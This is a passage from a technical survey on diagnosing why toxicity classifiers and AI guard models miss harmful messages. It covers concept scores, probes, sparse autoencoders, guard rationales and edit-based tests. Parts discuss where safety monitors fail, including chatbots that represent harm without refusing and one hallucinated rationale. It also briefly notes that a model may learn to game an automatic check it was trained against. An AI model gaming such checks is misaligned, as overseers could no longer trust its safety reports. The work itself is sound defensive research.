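The older classifiers already responded to explicit abuse, so Nejadgholi and colleagues expected implicit examples to be more useful for retraining them. To find such examples among unlabelled tweets, they devised a score called the Degree of Explicitness. They mix the representation of a new tweet, $r_{new}$, into the concept of explicit abuse:

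$$v_{new}^p = \frac{1}{N_v}\left(\sum_{j=1}^{N_v-1} r_C^{j} + r_{new}\right)$$

The Degree of Explicitness is the average TCAV score of these mixed vectors. With $N_v = 3$, each vector combines two explicit tweets with the new one, and its derivative is the average of the three tweets' derivatives. If the explicit tweets have derivatives of +1.5 each and the new tweet has −1, the average is positive. If the new tweet has −4 instead, the average is negative and the score falls.

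Harmless tweets can also score low, so a low score does not prove that a tweet is abusive. When the researchers sorted the East-Asian Prejudice tweets by this score, the older classifiers classified the low-scoring harmless tweets correctly but not the low-scoring abusive ones. People still have to label the tweets the method selects.

The usual alternative is to select the inputs on which the classifier is least confident, but the older classifiers were about as confident on implicit abuse as on explicit abuse. One reason, according to Nejadgholi and colleagues, is that deep networks give unreliable estimates of their own uncertainty. A simpler reason is that confidence does not indicate which verdict the classifier gave. A logit of +3 means a 95% probability of "harmful" and a logit of −3 means a 95% probability of "safe", so a caught insult and a missed insinuation can have the same confidence.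 The logit itself would distinguish the two, but Nejadgholi and colleagues did not compare it with the Degree of Explicitness.

They then added tweets from East-Asian Prejudice to the Wikipedia training data and retrained the classifier. For each way of selecting tweets, the table shows the number that worked best:

| Tweets added | F1, East-Asian Prejudice | F1, COVID-HATE | F1, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
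| None | 0.27 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| 3,000 with the lowest Degree of Explicitness | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| 4,000 with the lowest confidence | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| All 16,000 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.78 |

Selecting tweets by Degree of Explicitness gave substantially higher recall on the new abuse than selecting them by confidence, with slightly lower precision. It also did better than adding every available tweet, and it did not reduce performance on the original data.

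The advantage was smaller at some other sizes, and with 5,000 added tweets the two methods did about equally well. The experiment also lacks a comparison with 3,000 tweets chosen at random. Some of the improvement may come from the new subject and vocabulary, since the classifier trained on only 2,319 COVID-HATE tweets, most of which contained explicit abuse, scored 0.62 on East-Asian Prejudice.

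### Relying too much on one concept

In a later study, *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships*, the same group (Nejadgholi, Kiritchenko and colleagues, 2023) looked for the opposite error, in which a classifier treats one concept as enough to label a text abusive. Their main example was describing a protected group with words of disgust or anger. Such descriptions are often abusive, but people also quote them to object to them.

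The TCAV score counts how often a concept raises the logit, but takes no account of how far. The researchers therefore added a measure of magnitude:

$$\text{TCAV}_{mag}^{C,p} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X,\ S_{C,p}(x)>0} S_{C,p}(x)$$

They compared three public classifiers. For one called TweetEval, the magnitude was 0.15, compared with 0.01 for random concepts. For the other two, it was 0.05 or less. TweetEval also did worst on a test with 140 hateful sentences and 140 that objected to such hate, because it gave both kinds similar scores.

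This explains false positives better than misses, since a concept can be sufficient for a flag without being necessary. The 2023 paper describes amnesic probing, which removes a concept from the classifier's representations and checks whether the verdicts change. A developer could use it to find out whether the classifier depends on the concept.

### Does the classifier represent the harm at all?

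A low TCAV score is consistent with two faults. The classifier's representations may contain nothing that distinguishes the missed messages from harmless ones, or they may contain a distinction that has little or no effect on the logit. A developer can investigate which fault is present by training a probe on the representations to separate the missed messages from harmless messages on the same subject.

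The answer determines which part of the classifier to repair. Suppose the classifier's last step is a weighted sum of the representation $r$, $F = w \cdot r + b$. If a linear probe on $r$ separates the missed harmful messages from the harmless ones, some values of $w$ and $b$ would too, and retraining the last step may be enough. If the representations of the two groups overlap completely, any values that catch the missed messages will also flag the harmless ones, so the rest of the network has to change.

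| Result of the probe | Effect of shifting $r$ along the probe's direction | Likely fault | First repair to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot separate the misses from harmless messages | – | The harm is not represented | Retrain the whole network on examples of this harm, or supply missing context |
| Separates them | The logit hardly changes | The harm is represented but unused | Retrain the last step, or run the probe alongside the classifier |
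| Separates them | The logit rises | The harm is used, but too weakly or against opposing features | Lower the threshold, or look for masking |

The best-known evidence that a model can represent harm without acting on it comes from chatbots, whose refusal to answer corresponds to a classifier's verdict of "harmful". Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied three chatbots in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. For each chatbot, they computed two averages, one over its representations of harmful requests it had refused and one over its representations of harmless requests it had answered. They then checked which average was closer to the requests the chatbot had handled wrongly. Harmful requests that the chatbot had answered were closer to the harmful average at the last token of the request, but closer to the harmless average at the last token before the reply.

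To test whether the first position reflects harmfulness, Zhao and colleagues took harmless requests and appended a question, such as whether the request could cause harm. The chatbot's answer tended to change from no to yes when they shifted the representations along the harmfulness direction, but tended to stay no when they shifted them along the refusal direction. They then built a detector on the first position, called Latent Guard, and report that it matched or outperformed Llama Guard 3 across several kinds of attack.

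### Probes that find too much

A probe can succeed even if the original network had not detected the harm. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports F1 scores of 99%, 83% and 84% on three benchmarks for probes on the chatbot Llama-3.1-8B, and concludes that the chatbot's internal states already separate harmful from harmless content. But the probes have 12.6 million parameters, so they may have learned much of the distinction themselves.

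Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, made a stricter comparison. They tested probes and similar detectors on 15 chatbots with reworded harmful and harmless requests, and trained text-only classifiers on the same examples. When harm was scored at the end of the request, a classifier that used only words and word pairs ranked requests by harmfulness more accurately than the original Latent Guard in every chatbot. Other probes did about as well as classifiers that used a general-purpose summary of the text. The chatbots' representations therefore added little to what a developer could have learned from the wording.

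Just before the reply, the best detectors caught 44% of harmful requests. The chatbots refused 32%, with the same rate of false alarms. This looks like harm that the chatbots represented but did not act on. However, the detectors may have picked up the chatbots' inclination to refuse. To test this, Mishra and colleagues took requests that only one of two chatbots had refused and calculated

$$\Pi_{AB} = \pi_{AB} + \pi_{BA} - 1.$$

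Here $\pi_{AB}$ is the probability that chatbot A's detector gives a higher score to a request that only A refused than to one that only B refused. The result is zero if both detectors measure the same property of the request, since then $\pi_{BA} = 1-\pi_{AB}$, and positive if each detector follows its own chatbot's decisions. The detectors just before the reply followed those decisions, while those at the end of the request were largely independent of them. Some of the apparent gain came from replies that refused in words missing from the researchers' list of refusal phrases. A detector of this kind can't catch a request that the chatbot is entirely willing to answer.

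A developer who tests a safety classifier should make the same comparison. If a text-only classifier separates the misses from harmless messages as well as the probe does, the probe's success is weak evidence that the safety classifier had already represented the harm.

Even when a probe works, acting on what it finds may be difficult. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) studied hazards that language models miss in medical messages. Qwen 2.5 identified 65 of 144 dangerous cases, a recall of 45%, while a probe on its activations had an AUC of 98%. The paper describes this as a 53-point gap between what the model encodes and what it does, but AUC and recall are different measures. A better program for reading the model's answers also raised its recall to 73%.

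The probe's AUC is probably inflated as well. Half the cases were vignettes written by a doctor, and 66% of those were dangerous. The other half were real patients' messages, of which 6% were dangerous. A probe that only distinguished between the two sources would have had an AUC of about 83%.

Basu and colleagues also tried to correct the 79 misses by changing the model's activations. The most successful method corrected 19 of them but lost 4 of the 65 correct detections. They suggest retraining the model or using the probe as a separate monitor.

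### Concepts that nobody has named

All these methods require someone to choose the concept and its examples, and these can leave out the abuse that a classifier misses. *Breaking Bad Tokens* (2025) finds a chatbot's internal features for toxicity by feeding it a sequence of profane and derogatory terms. Features found this way may not respond to polite contempt. A concept's examples may share a subject as well as a kind of abuse, and its vector then mixes the two. Single units in the network are no easier to interpret, because many respond to several unrelated things.

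A sparse autoencoder is a network that tries to separate these mixtures. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the standard form. The autoencoder converts activations $x$ into a much longer list of features $z$, and then reconstructs $x$ from them:

$$z = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

Here $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function, often one that sets negative values to zero. Training minimises

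$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1.$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second keeps most features at zero for each input. People or language models then name each feature by reading the passages that activate it most.

*Qwen-Scope* (2026) builds a toxicity classifier from such features, selecting those that are active much more often on toxic texts than on clean ones. A developer can therefore trace every flag to particular features and words. A miss means too few of the selected features were active. The developer could then check whether some unselected feature responds to the missed text and to similar abuse, but not to harmless text on the same subject. Such a feature would suggest that the model represents the harm but the classifier does not use that information. The approach also works with guard models, as *NExT-Guard* (2026) extracts features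 for unsafe content from Qwen3Guard.

These features make a classifier's decisions easier to trace, but not necessarily more accurate. In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025), toxicity classifiers built on one layer of Google's Gemma 2 scored 0.794 with sparse features and 0.792 with the raw activations.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Less is Enough*, used a sparse autoencoder to list harmful ideas missing from a classifier's training data. They collected the toxicity-related features that were active anywhere in a large reference collection, $F_{ref}$, and in the training data, $F_{train}$. The missing features are

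$$F_{miss} = F_{ref} \setminus F_{train}.$$

One feature in the analysis responds to questions about robbery, and another to requests for help cheating in exams. A language model then wrote new training examples for each missing feature. These examples raised the classifier's area under the precision–recall curve, which measures how well it ranks toxic texts above others, from 39.0% to 49.1% in one set-up and to 62.6% in another.

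The list still depends on judgement, because Li and colleagues used a language model to identify the features related to toxicity, and that model may miss features for veiled abuse. A classifier may also respond to an idea whose feature is missing from its training data. For example, it may detect robbery from what it learned about burglary. To check, a developer could collect harmful messages that strongly activate each missing feature and measure the classifier's recall on them.

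## What do guard models' own explanations reveal about their misses?

Some guard models write a rationale for each verdict. When such a guard passes a harmful message, a developer can look for the mistake in the rationale without editing the message or inspecting activations. How much the rationale reveals depends on whether the guard writes it before or after reaching a verdict, and on whether it affects the verdict.

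### Guards that explain their verdicts

GuardReasoner, released in 2025, writes its reasoning before its verdict. According to Liu and colleagues, its training set has 127,544 examples with 460,659 reasoning steps written by another language model. GuardReasoner first learns to reproduce these steps. Its developers then train it on hard cases with direct preference optimisation, which teaches a model to favour better outputs over worse ones.

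OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard also reasons before giving a verdict. It follows a written policy, so a developer can check which clauses the reasoning mentions and which it leaves out.

ThinkGuard works in the opposite order. Wen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkGuard*, gave two larger models conversations with the correct safety labels and had them write critiques that justified the labels. They then trained Llama Guard 3 to output a label, followed by a critique. If $x$ is the input, $c$ the rationale and $y$ the verdict, the two orders are

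$$\text{GuardReasoner:}\quad c \sim P(c \mid x),\quad y \sim P(y \mid x, c)$$

$$\text{ThinkGuard:}\quad y \sim P(y \mid x),\quad c \sim P(c \mid x, y)$$

ThinkGuard writes its critique after its verdict, so the critique cannot have produced the verdict. The critiques in its training data always supported the label they followed, so when ThinkGuard wrongly outputs "safe", its critique will probably justify that label too.

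R²-Guard scores an input for several categories of harm and combines the scores through a graph of explicit links between categories. It can therefore miss a harmful input because a category score is too low or because a link is missing. Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, criticise this design as slow and hard to scale, because people have to define the categories by hand.

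Islam and Surdeanu's own guard, LEG, is a small text classifier with two outputs. One gives the verdict, and the other labels each word safe or unsafe instead of explaining the verdict in sentences. To create the word labels for training, the researchers asked GPT-4o-mini why each prompt is considered safe and, separately, why it is considered unsafe. One of the two questions always has a false premise, and language models tend to accept such premises, a weakness known as confirmation bias. The researchers kept the answers only if GPT-4o-mini gave the correct label both times, and used only the words it listed both times.

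This procedure yielded word labels for about two-thirds of the prompts in two datasets and 86% in a third. As a check, one person marked the unsafe words in 50 prompts from each dataset. The person's labels agreed only moderately with GPT-4o-mini's (kappa between 0.44 and 0.55), partly because the person marked longer phrases.

LEG's two outputs can disagree, which is useful for explaining misses. The verdict depends on a weighted average of the representations $h_i$ of all the tokens,

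$$v = \sum_i \alpha_i h_i,$$

while the word labels depend on each $h_i$ separately. If LEG passes a harmful prompt but marks some of its words unsafe, the network has represented the harm, and the fault probably lies in the averaging or the final step. If it marks no words, its explanation of the miss is empty.

### Finding the first false step

Suppose a company's policy prohibits insulting colleagues and also prohibits ridiculing them under cover of praise. A guard that reasons before its verdict passes the message "Thanks to Priya for another two-hour meeting. I've never slept better!" Its rationale has five steps:

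1. The message names a colleague, Priya.
2. It refers to a long meeting that she held.
3. The writer is grateful and feels well rested.
4. The policy prohibits insults, and the message contains none.
5. The message is safe.

The guard first goes wrong in step 3, where it mistakes sarcasm for gratitude. The developer can replace that step with "The writer means that the meeting was dull enough to sleep through", delete the later steps and let the guard continue. If the guard then flags the message, its original verdict depended on misreading the sarcasm. If it repeats step 4 and passes the message again, it has also overlooked the clause about ridicule, and the developer should correct that next.

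The replacement should supply the missing fact but not the conclusion, because a guard whose reasoning contains "The writer is breaking the policy by ridiculing Priya" will probably flag the message regardless of what caused the original miss.

Other rationales for the same message might go wrong in other ways:

| First false step | Example | Correction to try |
|---|---|---|
| Misread fact | "Priya is the name of a meeting room" | "Priya is a colleague" |
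| Wrong target or stance | "The writer is grateful" | "The writer means that the meeting was dull" |
| Overlooked policy clause | "The policy prohibits only insults" | Quote the clause on ridicule |
| Assumed innocent purpose | "These two are friends who tease each other" | "Nothing in the message shows that they are friends" |

Sometimes a rationale is accurate but leaves out something important. If the guard had noted only that the writer thanks a colleague for a meeting, the developer would have no false statement to correct. They would have to add the remark about sleeping to the rationale and see whether the verdict changes.

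### Asking another model afterwards

If a guard gives no reasons, its developer can show the message and the verdict to a second language model and ask why the guard passed it. The second model can offer only a hypothesis about the guard, as could the people who sorted misses by reading them. A question such as "Why is this message safe?" also risks confirmation bias, because it invites the model to defend the verdict.

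Liu and colleagues' experiments with REALGUARD show how convincing such hypotheses can be. REALGUARD starts as GuardReasoner, but training gradually replaces the written reasoning with a few internal steps in which the guard feeds its own activations back in as input. On request, a separate small model writes an explanation from the conversation and those activations. A language model judged 87.7% of the explanations for the largest guard acceptable, and people who checked 386 explanations agreed with such judgements 95% of the time.

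The researchers also trained a version of the explainer that received only the conversation. The judge still accepted 83.8% of its explanations, so it can accept an explanation that contains no information about how the guard reached its verdict. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that useful explanations are not necessarily faithful to the cause of a decision.

In one example, a user asks whether a heart medicine can be fatal, and a chatbot wrongly answers that it cannot. REALGUARD labelled the answer harmless, and the explanation describes it as factual. The guard may not have assessed whether the answer was true, and "factual" may be the explainer's guess, so the example doesn't show that the guard lacked the medical knowledge.

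### Rationales that describe what is not there

A guard model that writes out its reasoning can still misread the input. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Rationales Hallucinate*, studied this in models that judge memes. They tested five models that can read images on four datasets, which cover COVID-19 (Harm-C), US politics (Harm-P), misogyny (MAMI) and LGBTQ+ people (PrideMM). In the simplest set-up, a model described the meme, explained its judgement and then gave a verdict. More elaborate set-ups included having models debate the meme or crop the image for a closer look.

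The study distinguishes two kinds of hallucination. In a visual hallucination, the rationale describes something that the image does not show. The researchers used one language model to split each rationale into $n$ small factual claims and another to check each claim $e_i$ against the image $I$. The visual evidence score is the share of claims that the image supports:

$$\text{VES} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s(e_i, I)$$

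Here $s$ is 1 for a supported claim and 0 otherwise. In the simplest set-up, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL scored between 73.3% and 81.4% on the four datasets, so roughly a fifth to a quarter of its claims were unsupported. The 32-billion-parameter version scored slightly lower on all four. Claims about objects' properties and relations were unsupported more often than claims about which objects were present.

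Some of these failures involve correct statements. One rationale correctly named the actor who plays a television character, but the study counts this as a hallucination because the image shows no credits. A guard model may need such background knowledge to identify whom a meme attacks.

In a safety attribution hallucination, the rationale describes the image correctly but misjudges what makes it harmful or harmless. Let $y$ be the true label and $\hat{y}$ the verdict, with 1 for harmful. Let $\hat{a}$ be the harm that the rationale identifies, such as its target or type, and $a^*$ the harm that the annotators recorded. The study defines three errors:

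$$\begin{aligned}
\text{over-flagging:}\quad & y=0,\ \hat{y}=1,\ \hat{a}\neq\varnothing\\
\text{under-flagging:}\quad & y=1,\ \hat{y}=0,\ \hat{a}=\varnothing\\
\text{mis-attribution:}\quad & y=1,\ \hat{y}=1,\ \hat{a}\neq a^*
\end{aligned}$$

The safety attribution score is 1 minus the average of the three error rates. The researchers computed it only on rationales without visual hallucinations. These are the results for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in the simplest set-up:

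| Dataset | Accuracy of verdicts (%) | Over-flagging (%) | Under-flagging (%) | Mis-attribution (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm-C | 65.0 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 21.6 |
| Harm-P | 58.3 | 9.1 | 4.3 | 19.6 |
| MAMI | 74.4 | 4.1 | 17.5 | 8.5 |
| PrideMM | 66.5 | 6.2 | 9.0 | 33.0 |

The last column shows that a correct verdict can come with a wrong reason. On PrideMM, a third of the rationales for correctly flagged memes identified the wrong harm. Some mismatches may come from the annotation scheme, since Harm-C and Harm-P distinguish harm to individuals, organisations, communities and society, and one meme can harm several of these. Still, a guard that flags a meme for the wrong reason may well miss a similar one where that reason doesn't apply, so developers should also read some rationales for correct flags.

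Wang and colleagues conclude that models are more likely to invent harm than to overlook it, but their measure of under-flagging excludes much of what people would call overlooking. The judge counted a rationale only if it acknowledged clearly harmful content and then dismissed the harm in a way no reasonable reader could accept. A rationale that never mentioned the harmful content did not count. If the rates are shares of the missed memes, as the definitions suggest, then even on MAMI more than 80% of the rationales for misses either left the harm out or gave a defensible harmless reading. Omissions are therefore at least as important to look for as false statements.

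The elaborate set-ups often improved the verdicts without improving the rationales. Thyme, a method that trains a model to crop and enlarge parts of the image, raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 7 to 14 points but changed its visual evidence score by less than 2 points in either direction. DyFo, another method, lets the model choose whether to use such tools. Models used them on 1.6% to 66% of the memes, depending on the model and dataset, and many of the crops kept most of the image.

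The researchers' remedy, TCG-RL, gives a model a reward during training when looking more closely makes its rationale more accurate. For each meme, they first recorded the visual evidence score $F_{\text{ref}}$ of a rationale written without tools. If a rationale written with access to the tools scores $F$, the extra reward is

$$R = \lambda \times \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } F - F_{\text{ref}} > \epsilon\\ -1 & \text{if } F - F_{\text{ref}} < -\epsilon\\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

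where $\lambda$ sets the size of the reward and $\epsilon$ is a margin for noise. The model also gets rewards for a correct verdict, for the right format and for the accuracy of its rationale.

| | Visual evidence score (%) | Safety attribution score (%) | Accuracy of verdicts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest set-up | 73.3–81.4 | 72.7–80.7 | 56.9–71.4 |
| Thyme | 71.4–80.7 | 65.3–79.9 | 65.1–78.9 |
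| TCG-RL without the extra reward | 81.9–90.0 | 75.0–87.4 | 64.5–78.2 |
| TCG-RL | 94.5–97.8 | 76.8–86.0 | 65.3–78.0 |

TCG-RL nearly eliminated unsupported claims by this measure. However, training rewarded the model for passing the same kind of automatic check used in the test, so the model may partly have learned to write claims that pass it. The score also doesn't measure omissions, so a rationale with one true but irrelevant claim would score 100%.

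### Does the reasoning cause the verdict?

In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, Thyme misread the image in a harmful meme, but that may not be why it missed the harm. The meme presents bleach as a medicine against the virus. Thyme's rationale describes the bottle as a container of cough drops and dismisses the meme as a harmless political joke. TCG-RL flagged the same meme, but better vision may not be the reason. Its rationale mentions only "a product", not bleach, and bases the verdict on the captions, which Thyme had also read correctly. To find out whether the misreading caused the miss, one would have to correct it in Thyme's rationale and let Thyme finish.

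The results suggest that most false details do not affect the verdict. TCG-RL's visual evidence scores were 17 to 23 points higher than Thyme's, yet their average accuracy over the four datasets was almost the same, at 74.4% and 74.2%. If false details often caused wrong verdicts, removing most of them should have raised accuracy more. But the two models were trained differently, so other differences between them could have hidden a benefit.

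Liu and colleagues tested what happens when a guard model stops writing its reasoning. They trained the GuardReasoner models further, either with the written reasoning or on the labels alone. The table gives F1 averaged over three tasks: detecting harmful requests, harmful responses and refusals.

| Size (parameters) | Original GuardReasoner | Further training with reasoning | Further training on labels alone |
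|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 81.67 | 82.04 | 81.50 |
| 3 billion | 82.52 | 82.78 | 82.98 |
| 8 billion | 83.95 | 83.61 | 82.95 |

Without written reasoning, the guards scored at most one point lower than the originals, and on harmful requests they scored about half a point higher at all three sizes. A guard can evidently classify nearly as well without writing out its reasoning. This does not prove that the original GuardReasoner's verdicts did not depend on its written reasoning, because the further training may have taught the guards another way to reach the same verdicts.

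A more direct test changes only the rationale. The developer can delete it, cut it short or correct one step, and then have the guard give a verdict. If the guard passes the message in every case, it probably based its verdict on the message alone, and the first false step in the rationale didn't cause the miss. If only the correction changes the verdict, that step is a plausible cause. Guards like GuardReasoner are rarely trained on empty rationales, so a change in verdict after deleting the whole rationale is weaker evidence than a change after a small correction.

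Training a guard model to write explanations can improve its verdicts, even when each verdict comes before its explanation and so can't be influenced by it. Wen and colleagues compared ThinkGuard, which writes a critique after each verdict, with the same model trained only on labels. ThinkGuard's F1 averaged 74.8 across four benchmarks, compared with 72.3 for the label-only model. Most of the gain came from two benchmarks that neither model had trained on, and ThinkGuard did slightly worse on the one they had trained on.

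Islam and Surdeanu tested LEG by masking the words it had most confidently marked unsafe. Masking three words lowered the larger version's F1 from 87.8 to 37.8 on one dataset, but only from 88.0 to 77.7 on another. They conclude that the marked words are faithful explanations. However, they report no comparison with masking random words, and a harmful request often becomes harmless when its most important words are gone. Like the deletion tests of MTAG-Probe, this test provides little evidence about inputs that the guard already passes.

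### Accuracy and speed

Written reasoning is slow because the guard generates it one token at a time. Liu and colleagues measured several guards on the same benchmarks. In the table, F1 is again averaged over the three tasks, and recall is for harmful requests. All the models have about 8 billion parameters.

| Guard | Reasoning | F1 | Recall (%) | Time to verdict (ms) | Extra time for an explanation (ms) |
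|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner | Written, before the verdict | 84.0 | 89.6 | 792 | None |
| ThinkGuard | Written, after the verdict | 78.6 | 83.3 | 38 | 1,453 |
| REALGUARD | Internal | 84.9 | 88.3 | 57 | 245 |
| WildGuard | None | 81.7 | 90.5 | 74 | – |
| Qwen3Guard, "controversial" counted as safe | None | 84.5 | 78.0 | 64 | – |
| Qwen3Guard, "controversial" counted as harmful | None | 82.8 | 94.9 | 64 | – |

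GuardReasoner took more than ten times as long as WildGuard or Qwen3Guard, but it did not miss fewer harmful requests than WildGuard or the stricter setting of Qwen3Guard. It had a higher F1 than either, so it balanced misses and false alarms better. The comparison comes from REALGUARD's own developers, and the models were trained on different data, so small differences in F1 are not very informative.

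LEG is faster still, at 8 to 15 milliseconds per prompt, including its word labels. Islam and Surdeanu give GuardReasoner's time as 27 to 36 milliseconds, a figure they took from its developers, but this is hard to reconcile with the 792 milliseconds in the table. GuardReasoner writes about 270 tokens per input, so it would have to generate at least 7,500 tokens per second to finish within 36 milliseconds. The developers' figure is probably an average over many inputs processed at once, whereas Islam and Surdeanu ran LEG on one prompt at a time.

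A developer could save time by running a guard without written reasoning and asking it to reason only about messages that people report as misses. But when the guard reasons first, it may flag a message it had passed, and its rationale would then explain the new verdict rather than the miss.

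## How can one check that an explanation of a miss is correct?

Researchers usually check an explanation by deleting the words it highlights and running the classifier again. If the score falls a lot, the words mattered. This test works fairly well for flagged text, but a missed message already has a low score, which cannot fall much further. A more informative test is to make an edit that should get the message flagged if the explanation is right, and to compare its effect with that of edits that should make no difference.

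### Why deletion says little about a miss

If $R$ is the set of highlighted words, the deletion test measures

$$D = F(x) - F(x \setminus R).$$

An insertion test instead starts with an empty message, adds the words back with the highlighted ones first, and measures how quickly the score rises.

The earlier message "The office is nicer when you stay home" had a logit of −1.7, which is a 15% probability of "harmful". Deleting every word lowers this only to 12%, whereas the same deletion would lower a flagged message with a logit of 2 from 88% to 12%. For the missed message, good and bad explanations will both produce tiny changes in either test.

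When friendly words mask an insult, deleting the insult can change the logit a lot without showing why the classifier passed the message. For example, deleting "You are useless" from "You are useless, but thanks for the lovely card" lowers the logit from −0.8 to about −3.8, which shows that the classifier detected the insult. To test whether the friendly words caused the miss, the developer has to delete them instead.

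### Adding the cue, with controls

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, used an addition test on image classifiers. They wanted to confirm that some classifiers relied on an irrelevant signal $c$, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray, to recognise a class $j$. They added the signal to images that the classifier had put in other classes, and measured how often the verdict changed to $j$:

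$$\text{spurious score} = P\bigl(f(x + c) = j \mid f(x) \neq j\bigr)$$

They treated a score above 0.85 as proof that the classifier relied on the signal, and a score below 0.1 as proof that the classifier did not use it.

For missed messages, $j$ is "harmful" and $c$ is the cue that the explanation names. Changing a hospital tag doesn't change the patient's bones, so any change in the verdict must come from the tag. Adding an insult, however, changes the message itself, so the edit has to preserve the message's meaning, and the developer should make a matching edit to a harmless message.

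For example, a developer might think that a classifier misses contempt when the writer praises someone's absence instead of criticising their presence. The test turns the praise into the criticism it implies:

| | Original | Direct version |
|---|---|---|
| Missed message | "The office is so much nicer on the days you stay at home" | "The office is unpleasant on the days you come in" |
| Harmless message | "The office is so much nicer on the days the heating works" | "The office is unpleasant on the days the heating fails" |

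If the classifier flags both direct versions, it is probably reacting to "unpleasant". If it flags only the first, the explanation has passed a harder test.

The developer should compare the logits as well as the verdicts. Let $x_m$ be the missed message, $x_h$ the harmless one, and $x'_m$ and $x'_h$ their edited versions. The effect beyond that of the wording alone is

$$E = \bigl[F(x'_m) - F(x_m)\bigr] - \bigl[F(x'_h) - F(x_h)\bigr].$$

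Suppose the new wording raises the missed message's score from −1.7 to +0.3 and the harmless one's from −3.0 to −1.2. The rises are 2.0 and 1.8, so $E$ is only 0.2, and the new wording would have raised the score of almost any message. The verdicts alone would seem to support the explanation, because only the missed message crosses the threshold of 0.

Another control is to make random edits of the same size. If the explanation attributes the miss to two friendly words, the developer deletes two neutral words instead. An input that scores just below the threshold may be flagged after almost any edit, and random edits show how often this happens.

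### An example with forty misses

Suppose the developer collects 40 misses and rewrites each one as direct criticism. The classifier now flags 30 of them (75%). When the developer instead makes random edits that change the same number of words, the classifier flags 4 (10%).

Both kinds of edit start from the same messages, so the informative cases are those in which only one of them worked. In the least favourable case, the 4 messages that the random edits flipped are among the 10 that the rewriting failed to flip. The two edits then differ on 34 messages, and the rewriting succeeded on 30 of these. If neither kind of edit were really more effective, the probability of a result at least this good would be

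$$\frac{1}{2^{34}}\sum_{k=0}^{4}\binom{34}{k} \approx 0.000003.$$

The direct wording clearly made a difference, but it is less certain how often it would do so. With 40 messages, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 60% to 86%. If the developer thought of the explanation while reading these messages, they should also repeat the test on new ones.

These counts are evidence that the classifier recognises openly stated contempt only if it flags few of the harmless messages after the matching edit. If it flags 2 of 40, it distinguishes contempt from ordinary complaints fairly well, but if it flags 26, it mostly reacts to negative words.

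The rewriting may also have made the messages harsher without the developer noticing. Other people should therefore compare the two versions without knowing the purpose of the test, much as Karne's annotators checked that indirect and blunt requests had the same intent. The direct wording did not help with 10 of the misses, which need another explanation.

### Predicting the verdict on new messages

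More than one explanation may fit the same 40 misses. Perhaps the classifier needs direct criticism, or perhaps it needs an insulting word, and the rewritten messages happened to contain both. The developer can find out by choosing new messages for which the two explanations predict different verdicts:

| New message | If it needs direct criticism | If it needs an insulting word |
|---|---|---|
| "Nobody here can stand you" | Flagged | Missed |
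| "It must be hard work convincing people you're not an idiot" | Missed | Flagged |

The developer should write down the predictions before running the classifier, and compare their accuracy with that of a simple guess. If the classifier catches 70% of the new harmful messages, someone who always predicts "flagged" will be right 70% of the time. A better comparison is to have two groups of people predict the verdicts after only one group has read the explanation. If that group is right 85% of the time and the other 72%, the explanation has added 13 percentage points of accuracy.

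People can find an explanation helpful but still be unable to predict much with it. Adebayo and colleagues cite a 2020 user study by Alqaraawi and colleagues in which heat maps improved people's understanding of an image classifier but gave them only limited help in predicting its output on new images.

### Edits that produce unnatural text

Balkır and colleagues describe an objection to tests that delete words. A text with words missing may be unlike anything the classifier normally processes, so the score may change because the text is strange rather than because a particular word is gone. Deleting "thanks" from the message about the card leaves "You are useless, but for the lovely card". If the classifier flags this, the developer can't tell whether the missing "thanks" or the odd sentence is responsible.

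The usual reply is to replace words with fluent alternatives, as in "You are useless, but I saw the lovely card". A language model can write these, but it may put the original word back. Balkır and colleagues report that BERT predicts a hidden word correctly about half the time. If removing "thanks" always gets the message flagged, but the model restores "thanks" in half of the rewrites, the verdict changes only half the time and the word seems less important than it is. The developer should discard the rewrites that restore the original word. The developer can also read the remaining rewrites and judge whether each is a reasonable sentence, which Balkır and colleagues consider an advantage of the method.

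Fluent replacements can still change the meaning, so they do not remove the need for matched edits to harmless messages.

The objection is weaker for some edits. Correcting "idoit" to "idiot" makes the text more ordinary, so strangeness can't be the reason the classifier then flags it. When deleting particular words gets a message flagged, one can compare the result with random deletions. If those break the grammar just as badly but rarely get the message flagged, broken grammar is probably not the cause.

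### When several explanations are correct

An edit that changes the verdict does not prove other explanations wrong. In the example of the 40 misses, naming the target might get 12 messages flagged, including 9 of the 30 that direct criticism got flagged. Both explanations would be correct for those 9, and the two edits together would account for 33 of the 40 misses.

An explanation should not include changes that make no difference, however. Let $A$ be a set of edits and $A(x)$ the message after all of them. The set is minimal if

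$$F(A(x)) > \tau \quad\text{and}\quad F(B(x)) \leq \tau \ \text{ for every } B \subsetneq A.$$

A set of edits is minimal if making all of them gets the message flagged but leaving out any one does not. One message can have several minimal sets. The earlier message with "muppit" had at least two, one that only corrected the spelling and one that only stated the insult openly. Its friendlier version had one that combined two edits.

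Attribution methods such as Shapley values and integrated gradients can also highlight different words without either being wrong. Correcting spelling before classification is easy, but teaching a classifier to recognise indirect criticism usually requires new training data, so the explanation that covers the most misses is not always the most useful to a developer choosing a repair.

### Attribution on realistic failures

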